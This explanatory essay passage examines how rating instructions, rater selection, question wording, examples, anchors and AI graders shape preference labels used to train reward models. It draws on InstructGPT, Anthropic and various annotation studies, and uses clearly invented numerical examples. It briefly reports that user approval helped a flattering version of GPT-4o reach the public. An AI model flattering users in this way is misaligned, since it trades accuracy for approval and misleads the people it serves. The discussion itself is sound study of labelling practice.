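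Wu and colleagues also knew who their raters were. They tested applicants on 300 groups of images and hired 61%. They employed 50 labellers and 7 quality checkers, who reviewed at least a tenth of the work. The published details show a fairly even split between women and men, but 50 of the 57 were aged between 18 and 35. The group does not represent the public, but anyone using the dataset can see the skew and allow for it, which is much harder with anonymous volunteers.

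## How instructions bring raters into line with the task creator

A tenant who wants their boiler fixed knows which draft email they would send to their landlord, without a written definition of a good one. A paid rater doesn't have that need to guide them, so the task creator has to tell them what to look for. Even conscientious raters need this guidance, because one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. A reward model trained on labels from both learns a mixture of the two meanings that neither rater had in mind.

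Rating instructions give all raters one standard, which comes from the task creator. Like the raters, the task creator usually isn't the person who made the request. Each step the task creator takes leaves raters with less to decide. Task creators start with definitions, and many go on to rank the criteria, supply worked examples, test applicants, correct mistakes and remove raters who disagree too often.

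### Definitions, priorities and examples

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT show how this works. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reprints a long excerpt from the version for the final evaluation, in which raters judged whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The excerpt defines a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task, then lists examples. A helpful answer isn't "overly long or rambling", so a rater who admires the four-paragraph boiler email has a reason to mark it down. It also doesn't take "football" to mean American football, as a rater in the United States might.

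Some definitions require raters to guess too much. Early in the project, OpenAI asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to speculate about how a customer would use the text. It switched to narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. Raters can answer these more consistently, but if they notice a harm that none of the questions covers, they can only reflect it in the overall score.

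Raters also need to know what to do when the criteria conflict. In the final evaluation, they generally had to favour the more truthful and harmless answer. They could choose the other answer only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a "high stakes domain" such as medicine or law. Suppose draft B of the boiler email is far more persuasive but slightly misstates tenancy law. The exception doesn't apply to legal advice, so raters would choose draft A. During training, when helpfulness came first, they could have chosen B.

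OpenAI's researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the evaluation because "this is what we really care about". They didn't do the same in training because they would have had to decide when a model should refuse a request, a problem they left for later work. Their reasons for changing the order had little to do with what raters thought.

Raters still had to decide what counted as "much more helpful". For borderline cases, OpenAI told them to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. OpenAI was asking raters to imagine having a genuine user's stake in the answer.

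Worked examples leave less room for interpretation. Raters learn from one example that a truthful answer to why Hillary Clinton went to jail should reject the premise instead of saying the matter is unclear. In a separate task on toxic language, OpenAI described two plausible outputs, one slightly more plausible but also slightly more toxic than the other, and told raters to rank the less toxic one higher. Raters who would have weighed the two qualities differently have to follow the example in such a case, but they still have to judge which other cases are similar enough for it to apply.

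### Tests, corrections and removal

Besides telling raters how to judge, task creators can use a qualification test to choose them. OpenAI's researchers labelled a set of answers themselves, then measured how often applicants agreed with them on which content was sensitive and which answers were better. They used 75% agreement as a rough cutoff for each. They also scored applicants' own replies to delicate requests, looking for about 6 out of 7, and asked which topics or cultural groups applicants felt able to judge. An applicant who disagreed with a third of the researchers' rankings was likely to fail, whether they had misread the answers or valued different things.

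Once hired, raters could use a shared chat room to ask the researchers about difficult cases. The replies worked as extra rules for everyone who read them. Feedback on hidden test questions can have the same effect, because a rater who learns that the expected answer was B will look for what made B better and reward it next time.

Removing raters who disagree too often extends the entry test to people already doing the work. It can make the data look better without improving anyone's judgement. In an invented example, 70 of 100 raters always prefer the more thorough draft of an email and 30 always prefer the shorter one. Two raters picked at random agree about 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the task creator likes thorough drafts and removes the 30, agreement rises to 100%. Nobody is reading more carefully, and the data no longer shows that some people want a short email.

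Screening did not clearly make OpenAI's raters more consistent with one another. Screened raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, while raters hired from the same vendors without the screening test agreed on 77.3%. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. The instructions may have done more than the screening to make raters agree, or most people may simply have found InstructGPT better. But the test selected for agreement with the researchers, which agreement among raters does not measure.

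### What Anthropic left to its crowdworkers

In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic instead let their crowdworkers mostly decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, because they wanted to test their training methods, not prescribe definitions. They hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make their data as good value for money as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. They chose workers by the quality of their writing, on the theory that people who write well and have interesting conversations also judge answers well. They banned a few for very poor work but didn't remove people for disagreeing.

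The crowdworkers still got a good deal of guidance. A page of expanded instructions told them to ask whether a reply was a "thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" to help, and included marked examples. In one, somebody asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs and the model quotes $317, a figure it had no way of knowing. The researchers comment, "Never reward such behavior!" In another, somebody asks how to introduce a new dog to their cat, and the model first asks for a description of the pets. The researchers mark this reply down for being indirect, though some pet owners would be happy to answer. The researchers also discussed hard cases with their regular workers on Slack, much as OpenAI did in its chat room.

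For the data on harmful behaviour, Anthropic had crowdworkers provoke the model and pick the *more harmful* of its two replies. The chosen reply was therefore the worse one in this task but the better one in the helpfulness task, so anyone using the data has to know which instructions the worker had.

The agreement figures can't show which company's approach worked better. Anthropic's 63% is the agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, while OpenAI's 73% is the agreement among raters, measured on different material.

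### More recent rules

Accounts of newer guidelines come largely from leaks. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported a rule change for contractors rating Google's Gemini models. The contractors could previously skip requests that required expertise they lacked, and OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip such requests. The new rule was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Contractors had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked expertise.

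Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. That is a fair reason to keep a non-expert's rating. But raters used to decide for themselves whether they were competent to judge, and the new rule requires them to rate medical answers they can't check. If the note gets separated from the rating, people could mistake a good layout score for a good score on medical accuracy.

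OpenAI now has hundreds of contractors rating answers to real ChatGPT conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, quotes a leaked guide that defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors read the user's request, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several answers. Sometimes they also see a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which gives them some of the context that onlookers usually lack. When a rating looks strange, the contractor's summary of the request could help an auditor tell whether the contractor misread it or had a different idea of a good answer.

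Raters give scores from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, and OpenAI wants less flattery, fewer emojis and less "AI-speak". Under the wording rules described in Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write "I found some information", for example, but not "I know what that's like", because it shouldn't claim personal experience. A lonely user might prefer the second phrase, but OpenAI has good reason to write some rules that go against what users enjoy, because users' approval helped a flattering version of GPT-4o reach the public.

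One of the project's reviewers complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. This is a single anonymous account, but OpenAI also revised its instructions during the InstructGPT project, both to clear up confusion and because the researchers changed their minds about what they wanted to measure. Labels from before and after such a revision may follow different standards, even if the same careful person produced them all.

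Other OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, some of whom audit the others. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes a worker who said using AI is "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed quickly. Auditors may not explain why they suspect somebody, because people who know the warning signs can hide them. Removing raters for using AI protects their own judgement, while removing them for disagreeing replaces it with the task creator's. Neither helps if a rater doesn't care, as with a contractor for several firms who admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worse one.

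### Asking for a rule or an opinion

Whether a task creator should want raters to agree depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief that the task creator has written down, as when moderators enforce a social media company's policy. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey.

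To test the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 MTurk workers in the UK into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" One of these two groups got detailed guidelines and was told to disregard personal feelings. The other got only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members.

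| Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first row shows 73.9% agreement, but a kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%. Chance agreement can be that high when roughly 80% of all labels fall into the same category. The raters' agreement was therefore only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

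Giving raters the short definition did no better than asking for their opinions, even though the accompanying question was about criteria rather than feelings. Raters given the definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as those asked for their opinions, so they were probably still using their own idea of hate speech. A task creator who gives raters a one-sentence definition of "helpful" may likewise be collecting their opinions without realising it.

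Detailed guidelines, together with the instruction to disregard feelings, raised agreement a lot. This wasn't because raters gave nearly every post the same label, since the implied chance agreement in that group was only a little higher, at about 71%. But the researchers had picked posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, so the gain might be smaller on ordinary posts. High agreement also doesn't make the labels valid, since twenty people can all misread a rule in the same way or correctly apply a bad one.

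In prescriptive work, disagreement means that a rater has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. Task creators often can't tell which. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reports that most projects don't record which guideline a rater relied on for each item, and proposes that they should. If ten raters cite the same rule but reach opposite conclusions, the rule probably needs rewriting.

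Another advantage of detailed guidelines is that, if the task creator publishes them, outsiders can see which belief the data contains and argue with it. But guidelines take expertise to write, and they never cover every case, so raters' own views still affect the ratings in the cases they leave out.

In descriptive work, disagreement may reflect either a real difference of opinion or a careless click. Descriptive work also needs many raters. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that collected labels from 641 people, but on only 15 examples. They warn most strongly against collecting data that represents neither people's opinions nor a single standard. Anthropic's 2022 project comes close to this, since it invited personal interpretations but also told workers which replies to reward.

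### Three jobs a rater might be doing

A doctor who checks whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine isn't applying the company's belief, and a survey of opinions wouldn't establish the dose. The three roles Coyne describes (extension, evidence and authority) make room for such cases, because evidence can be about facts as well as about what a community thinks.

| Role | Suitable question | Suitable raters | Suitable checks | How to combine labels |
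|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | People who judge as the designers would | Designers' own labels; inter-rater agreement | One final label |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this true? | People with relevant knowledge | Inter-rater agreement | Usually one final label |
| Evidence about opinions | Would most people find this offensive? | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Share of raters on each side |
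| Authority | Should the system be able to produce this? | A random or representative group | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | A fair procedure, perhaps majority vote |

If raters are there to extend the designers' judgement, they succeed by conforming to it, because a label is only a prediction of what the designers would have said. Screening applicants for agreement with the designers and removing raters who begin to disagree both serve that purpose.

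The same practices can ruin the value of raters' agreement as evidence. Suppose raters each have a 70% chance of correctly spotting a factual error and make their mistakes independently. A majority of 11 will be right about 92% of the time. If the task creator has trained them all to copy its view, their votes are no longer independent, and 11 of them may be no more reliable than the task creator alone. When raters judge facts, their agreement is evidence only if they reached it separately.

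When ratings are meant to show people's opinions, even honest agreement among raters can be the wrong goal. If 30% of people find a joke offensive, about 30% of the raters in a good sample should say so, and recording only the majority's label hides their objection.

Making raters conform defeats the purpose of giving them authority. A representative group can settle a question on which reasonable people differ only if the designers accept answers they dislike. If the designers remove members for giving such answers, they are still making the decision themselves.

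Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, and OpenAI's researchers did write that they were "aligning to our preferences". But they also told raters to work out what the user had intended. Coyne allows for this kind of overlap, and says that designers who want raters to track something other than the designers' own taste should choose raters who are good at tracking it. By that standard, the 75% cutoff looks less suitable, because the researchers hadn't written the customers' requests either, and an applicant who disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have understood the customer better.

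Anthropic's project counts as evidence in Coyne's scheme, because the researchers chose workers for their apparent judgement and left the main terms open. Coyne criticises the Slack discussions of hard cases for mixing the researchers' opinions into that evidence, though the discussions may have been necessary in practice. Coyne also faults the general wording of OpenAI's instructions. A rater who has to make sure that answers are harmless may not know whether to apply company policy, their own conscience or the standards of their community. Raters will probably choose differently, which may explain part of the low agreement in such projects.

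Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each kind of question, with different raters and instructions. A company can decide for itself whether its chatbot sounds cheerful or formal. It should look for knowledgeable raters to check a medicine dose, and consult the community about what is offensive. Representatives with real authority should decide whether a chatbot takes sides in a political controversy. Separate projects would cost more, and somebody would still have to decide how much each set of labels should count in the final model.

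The role a company gives its raters also affects who is responsible for the result. A company that uses raters to extend its own judgement remains responsible for what its model learns. But if it selects raters who agree with its staff and then claims that the model reflects the public's values, it appears to share responsibility with people who never had a real say.

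## How instructions bias the ratings

Detailed instructions can lead raters to agree on an answer that most users wouldn't choose. Measuring inter-rater agreement can fail to reveal this, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A, which is short and friendly, to the more thorough answer B. Raters without instructions choose A 55% of the time. The task creator then adds a guideline in favour of thorough answers. Anyone who judged by the guideline alone would choose A only 10% of the time. But raters don't follow guidelines perfectly, so suppose they give this one a weight of 0.8 and their own opinion a weight of 0.2. The share of raters who choose A is then

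0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 55% = 19%

Two independent raters agree if both choose A or both choose B. That happens 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time without the guideline and 0.19² + 0.81² = 69.2% of the time with it.

| Weight on the guideline | Raters who choose A | Two raters agree | Distance from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 50.5% | 5 points |
| 0.22 | 45% | 50.5% | 15 points |
| 0.8 | 19% | 69.2% | 41 points |
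| 1 | 10% | 82% | 50 points |

When the guideline has a weight of 0.8, agreement is almost 19 points higher than without it, but the distance from users grows from 5 points to 41. Correcting for chance doesn't reveal the problem, because Fleiss' kappa also rises, from 0.01 to 0.38, if the two answers appear in random order. At a weight of 0.22, agreement is the same as without the guideline, although most raters now prefer B.

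Labels that matched the users perfectly would do badly on this check, because two users picked at random agree only 52% of the time. A task creator who required 65% agreement would reject those labels and accept the ones that are 41 points off.

A reward model trained on the instructed raters' choices would also learn the wrong preference. It would score B 1.45 points above A on the Bradley-Terry scale, whereas the users' choices put A 0.41 points ahead. With enough instructed raters, a majority vote would almost always favor B. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether labels measure preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

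### Missing criteria and fixed priorities

Instructions can cause such a shift by leaving out a criterion. A checklist for the boiler email might cover accuracy, completeness and tone, but not whether the tenant can easily send the draft from a phone. A rater who notices that draft B is too long for a phone has nowhere to record it. Conscientious raters may ignore the problem because they stick to the checklist.

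A fixed order of priorities can have a similar effect on listed criteria. Suppose raters must choose the more accurate answer and may consider clarity only when both answers are equally accurate. A tiny difference in accuracy then outweighs a huge difference in clarity. If raters see some difference in accuracy in 80% of pairs, clarity can decide only the other 20%, which leaves little data for teaching the reward model about clarity. In the InstructGPT evaluation, OpenAI reduced this effect by making an exception for much more helpful answers.

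Guidance can also improve labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares three similar sets of preference pairs, all labeled by the same annotators, by using each set to improve a reward model. The model's average score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and notes on the type of request and the qualities to look for.

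That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guidelines, since the annotators received the notes at the same time. A language model had generated both the guidelines and the notes. The scores also come from benchmarks whose answers reflect someone's criteria, so a higher score doesn't prove that the labels moved closer to what users want.

### Changing the question

A task creator can shift ratings just by rewording the question, without adding any criteria. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with random assignment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, although their raters compared moves in a simple game instead of chatbot answers.

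Participants learned to drive a delivery vehicle around a grid, then judged pairs of short paths. A rater could sensibly judge a path by the points collected or by the quality of the driving decisions. These criteria can conflict. For example, turning away from the destination to pick up a coin may earn more points on a short path but be a worse decision.

The researchers asked three groups of nine people different questions. One group answered the plain question "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards points collected, and the shift was statistically significant. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards good play, but that shift could have been due to chance.

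In a second version of the game, tunnels carried the vehicle to random places, so a good decision could turn out badly. For this version, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider how well each path had turned out, but the question significantly shifted people towards judging the decisions instead. Rewording a question may therefore move the ratings in a direction the task creator didn't intend.

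Training had a much clearer effect than rewording. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught groups of ten to calculate one of the two measures, showed them a worked example and had them practise with feedback. Both groups' choices moved significantly towards the measure they had learned. But although the people trained to count points followed their instructions more closely, a model trained on their labels played comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to a technical weakness in learning from that measure.

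These groups were small, and a chatbot's answer has far more qualities than a path across a grid. The experiments show that wording can affect preference labels, but not how much difference it makes to ask "Which answer is more helpful?" instead of "Which would you rather receive?"

### Copying the examples

Examples are meant to clarify a task, but people may imitate features of them that the task's creator never meant to require. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied this in 14 datasets used to test language models. The crowdworkers in those projects wrote questions rather than rating outputs, so the results apply to rating only by analogy.

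The researchers read the examples in each project's instructions and looked for recurring phrases of at least two words. They merged similar phrases and took the most frequent as the dominant pattern. On average, 72.7% of the instruction examples contained it, and so did 60.5% of the items workers then produced.

The QUOREF dataset tests whether a reader can work out which person or thing a text refers to. About 36% of the examples in its instructions used the pattern "What is the name", as did about 59% of the questions workers wrote. In another dataset's section on how long events last, all three examples used "how long", as did 87.6% of the collected questions.

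The 60.5% overstates how much people copied the examples, because they would have used some of the same patterns anyway. In several datasets, the dominant pattern was just "What" followed by a word such as "is" or "did", which is an ordinary way to begin a question.

In a small comparison, the researchers asked ten graduate students in language processing to write questions for two of the tasks, using instructions with and without examples.

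| Task and pattern | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| How long events last: "how long" | 38% | 68% |
| What a text refers to: "What is the name" | 8% | 32% |

Without examples, the students also used more patterns, 10 instead of 4 for one task and 9 instead of 5 for the other. These percentages are rough because there were only ten people, but they suggest that the examples caused a good part of the repetition.

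Longer lists of examples didn't necessarily prevent copying. In five datasets, the pattern was more common in at least some of the collected data than in the instructions, and the instructions for four of them had ten or more examples. A long list may not help if its examples resemble each other.

To see whether the repetition affected models' scores, Parmar and colleagues split the test questions in seven of the datasets by whether they contained the dominant pattern. A small model trained only on questions with the pattern scored an average of 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the others. When they trained the model on all the questions, the averages were closer, at 56.4 and 52.4. A test made up mostly of one kind of question can therefore make a model look better at the whole task than it is.

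DROP is a dataset of questions about numbers in texts. The examples in its instructions mostly asked how many field goals, yards, points or touchdowns there were. A model trained only on questions with this pattern scored 75.7 on them and 31.8 on the rest. Training on the full dataset, which included questions without the pattern, raised the second score to 78.9, so the low score wasn't simply because those questions were harder.

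The researchers conclude that larger models are generally less sensitive to instruction patterns. In the main results, the larger model had a gap of only 1.4 points after training on all the questions. In another model family, however, both sizes scored about 10% lower on questions without the pattern. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the effect may differ in size in today's systems.

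A rater might copy a judgement the way these workers copied a phrase. If the shorter answer wins in every example in the rating instructions, raters may decide that the task creator prefers short answers and mark down a long answer to a question that needs one. The dataset results make this plausible, but they can't show how often it happens.

### A number beside the answer

Raters can also stay too close to a number they see before choosing their own, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Earlier research had found that people rated chatbot replies more consistently when they compared them with a reference reply worth 100. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked whether raters agreed because they all stayed close to 100.

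The researchers had 77 MTurk workers rate the readability and coherence of 50 sets of replies from three chatbots, using any numbers they liked. They randomly chose some workers to see a reference reply marked 100 for both qualities, and also varied whether the two questions appeared on one screen or separately. In this table, a consistency of 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Without the reference | With the reference |
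|---|---|---|
| Average rating, one screen | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| Average rating, separate screens | 61.3 | 69.0 |
| Consistency on readability, one screen | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Consistency on coherence, one screen | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Consistency on readability, separate screens | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Consistency on coherence, separate screens | 0.15 | 0.73 |

The reference raised the average rating in both layouts and increased consistency in three of the four comparisons. Some of the added consistency may be a real improvement, because raters who can use any number need a shared idea of what the numbers mean. But the study didn't measure what the chatbots' users thought, so it can't show whether an average of 59 or 73 was closer to their opinion.

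The study also can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the reference reply. Reading a good human reply would probably make a chatbot's reply look worse, so the number seems more likely to have raised the ratings. The researchers left that question for a later study.

Workers who took less time than average were generally more consistent, so consistency wasn't a sign of care either. For readability, with both questions on one screen and no reference, consistency was 0.75 among the 11 faster workers and 0.23 among the 7 slower ones. The groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

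An anchor that raises every reply's rating by the same amount doesn't change which chatbot comes first. It would matter to a company that required an average rating of 70 before releasing a model, because the same replies could fail without the anchor and pass with it. Preference pairs avoid much of this problem, since a rater who likes both answers more because of the anchor still has to choose between them.

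However, numbers can affect choices between two options if each option has its own number. In another experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, about 40 people per group saw each path's value on one of the two measures. Nobody told them to use it, but their choices shifted significantly towards the measure they saw. A task creator who displays an automatic quality score beside each answer might shift raters' choices in the same way.

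### Guessing what the task creator hopes for

If the instructions mention that the company has spent a year making its new model warmer, a rater can guess which answer the company hopes will win, even if no rule favours warm answers. Psychologists have worried about such cues for decades. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term demand characteristics for all the cues that convey an experiment's hypothesis to participants. They include rumours, the way researchers recruit people and the procedure itself. For example, participants who take the same test before and after a treatment can tell that the researchers expect a change.

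Orne thought that participants wanted to be "good subjects" who produced useful results, and that they often behaved as the hypothesis predicted without consciously deciding to. People did strange things for an experimenter. When asked to do five push-ups, acquaintances who had agreed to do a favour typically replied "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment replied "Where?" Other participants added up random digits for hours, even when they had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces.

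Orne described these trials as highly informal, with three or four people in each group. They are also better evidence that people obey explicit requests than that people guess a hypothesis and try to confirm it. Orne suspected that very obvious cues could backfire, because participants trying to be honest would lean the other way.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, later tested the idea by telling people the hypothesis outright. They repeated five political studies with more than 12,000 online participants. In one, participants chose between news items from different outlets, and some first learned that the researchers expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party. Across the studies, telling people the hypothesis didn't make their answers fit it any better.

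Even a $0.25 bonus for supporting the hypothesis had an effect only in some cases, and the researchers found no detectable difference when they pooled all the experiments. One reason may be that participants weren't paying attention. About a third of them could pick out the hypothesis without help, and in the first survey, stating it explicitly raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points, depending on the experiment.

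Other large studies have also found small effects or none. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) ran seven experiments that deliberately pressured around 19,000 participants to behave in a certain way. Mummolo and Peterson describe the resulting effects as modest. A study of 2,254 people, *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, found no evidence of such effects. A recent review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that their potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

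*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies and finds that telling people what to expect moved their responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average, though the effect varied a lot. If the same shift applied to raters who were evenly split between two answers, and their preferences followed a bell curve, about 58% would choose the answer the hint favoured. The change is small for each rater, but if all of them had read the same hint, a reward model would learn to score that answer about 0.3 points higher than the other.

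On this evidence, most raters probably won't distort their judgements much only because they have guessed what a company wants. Written rules can still have a large effect. Survey participants can usually ignore a hypothesis and still get paid, while raters who ignore a guideline may fail hidden test questions and lose their work. In the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply. Regular raters may also learn a task creator's tastes from months of corrections, which a single online survey can't reproduce.

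Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement because they believed their answers would train an AI system and wanted it to learn good norms. Telling raters what their work is for could therefore change their answers, even if the task creator doesn't hint at a preferred one.

### When the shift is a choice

A task creator can reply that instructions are sometimes meant to move raters away from users' preferences. Somebody has to decide what a good answer is, and a company may want its chatbot to give an accurate answer even when users would prefer a charming one. Coyne quotes a 2020 OpenAI project that aimed for summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments".

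Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues go further and recommend deliberately influencing raters so that their choices fit the assumptions of the algorithm that will learn from them. Everyone in their experiments learned how the game awarded points, and the researchers tried to change only how people used that knowledge to choose. No question they could have asked was entirely neutral, because even "Which path do you prefer?" leaves people to pick their own standard, and they may pick different ones.

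The reply holds if the task creator chose the standard knowingly and tells people that the labels follow it. Suppose answer A, which 60% of users prefer, is charming but gives the wrong legal notice period for leaving a flat. A guideline that moves raters 41 points towards the accurate answer then works as intended. Many of those users would presumably change their minds if they knew about the mistake. The case for overruling users is strongest when the guideline protects them from something they can't easily see.

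It is much weaker when nobody chose the shift. QUOREF was designed to test whether readers could keep track of people and things in a text, but ended up with about 11,000 training questions asking for a name. A deliberate standard can go wrong too. If a task creator asks for thorough answers as a rough substitute for accurate ones, raters may reward length, and the same 41 points are then a mistake. Raters also have to be able to apply the standard. When told to favour accuracy, those who can't check the notice period may choose the answer that sounds more certain.

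A company with a defensible rating standard still can't claim that its labels show what users prefer. In the example, 81% of raters chose B. The company can say that its raters found B more accurate, but it can't use the 81% as evidence that users agree.

### AI graders that apply written criteria

A language model that grades answers might follow a guideline more closely than people do. If it completely followed the guideline in the invented example, it would choose A 10% of the time, 50 points below the users' figure. Two such graders, if independent, would agree 82% of the time. Two runs of the same model aren't independent, so they could agree even more often, and a task creator might mistake that agreement for reliability.

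An AI grader may also follow criteria loosely and add its own preferences. The judge model in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, for example, seemed to favour changes in style. If a grader prefers a long answer, the cause may be the wording of the criteria, a habit of the model or both, and the label alone is not enough to tell which. This is even harder to tell when a model writes the guidelines, as one did for the human annotators of *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

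There is little direct evidence on whether AI graders pass on the bias of the person who wrote their criteria. It seems likely, because the criteria are part of the text they are given, but this is an inference from how they work.

The method in *AIR* (2025) could be adapted to measure the instruction author's bias. *AIR* trained the same starting model on different sets of 30,000 preference pairs, changing one part of the process at a time, including how the pairs were labelled. To adapt this, an AI grader would label the same pairs under two versions of the criteria, and a model would be trained on each set of labels. Genuine users would then have to judge the two models' answers to their own requests, because an AI grader using either version of the criteria would favour the model trained on that version.

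## Measuring and reducing the differences

In the earlier invented example, 60% of users preferred the short answer A, but only 19% of the paid raters whose guideline favoured thorough answers chose it. A company with only these two figures couldn't tell how much of the 41-point gap came from who was judging and how much from the guideline.

### An experiment that separates the causes

The company needs two more groups, paid raters without the guideline and genuine users with it. All four groups judge the same pairs of answers. This table gives invented figures for the share of each group that chooses answer A.

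| | Without the guideline | With the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 60% | 40% |
| Paid raters | 55% | 19% |

Without the guideline, paid raters differ from users by 5 points. Giving paid raters the guideline adds another 36, for a total difference of 41. The company could instead split the 41 points by giving users the guideline first. That moves users by 20 points, and the other 21 are the gap between users and paid raters who both have it. The effect of who is judging is therefore 5 points or 21, depending on whether people have the guideline. The guideline moves paid raters 16 points further than users, perhaps because paid raters can lose work by ignoring it.

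An experiment like this has to be fairly large. With 1,000 independent judgements per group, the standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance) is about 2.2 points for the 5-point gap and 3 points for the 16-point difference.

The company can randomly assign who sees the guideline, but not who has a real problem such as a broken boiler, so users and paid raters will differ in age, interests and knowledge of the request as well as in pay. The company could add a group of users who judge strangers' requests. Comparing their ratings with those of users who judge their own requests would show roughly what an onlooker misses. If the company pays a random half of this extra group, it can also measure the effect of pay alone. Some users will leave when they see a page of instructions, and those who stay may be unusually patient, so the company should check how many people drop out of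 each group.

A published study with all four groups is hard to find, and the closest ones include only some of them. Röttger and colleagues varied the guidelines at random in their hate-speech experiment, but they paid every participant. The 2007 study of Pittsburgh's bus information line compared real callers with recruited subjects, but each caller had a different conversation.

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 paid Prolific workers to five layouts for the same task that differed only in the arrangement of the questions. Every group read the same definitions and examples and labelled the same 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither.

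| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

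Across layouts, the share of tweets rated offensive varied by 7.4 percentage points and the share rated as hate speech by 6.7, although the rules and examples stayed the same. The experiment can't show whether layout would affect genuine users as much.

### Testing one group's model on another group's choices

A cheaper method uses existing data. Researchers train a reward model on one group's choices and check how often it correctly predicts another group's. If it is less accurate than a model trained on the second group's choices, the two groups may be rewarding different things.

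Kirstain and colleagues ran such a test on three models that score computer-generated images, using 500 choices by users of the Pick-a-Pic app. Wu and colleagues tested the same three models on choices by two groups of paid workers, one that labelled the ImageReward dataset and one that labelled HPD v2, which Wu's team built. Both groups worked from written criteria.

| Model | Source of its training choices | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic users | Accuracy on ImageReward workers | Accuracy on HPD v2 workers |
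|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic users | 70.5% | 62.9% | 79.8% |
| HPS | Users of an image-generation channel on Discord | 66.7% | 61.2% | 77.6% |
| ImageReward | Instructed paid workers | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% |

Figures are comparable only within a column, because some datasets are easier to predict than others. Two people agreed on 78.1% of the HPD v2 pairs but on 65.3% of the ImageReward pairs.

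On the first two test sets, the two models trained on users' choices predict the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users better, and the model trained on paid workers' choices predicts those workers' choices better. ImageReward barely beat CLIP-H (60.8%) at predicting the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users, although CLIP-H is a general model for matching images to text and was not trained on preferences. Kirstain and colleagues also used about 14,000 of the users' choices to rank 45 versions of the image generators. Rankings based on HPS correlated with the users' ranking at 0.67, and those based on ImageReward at 0.49.

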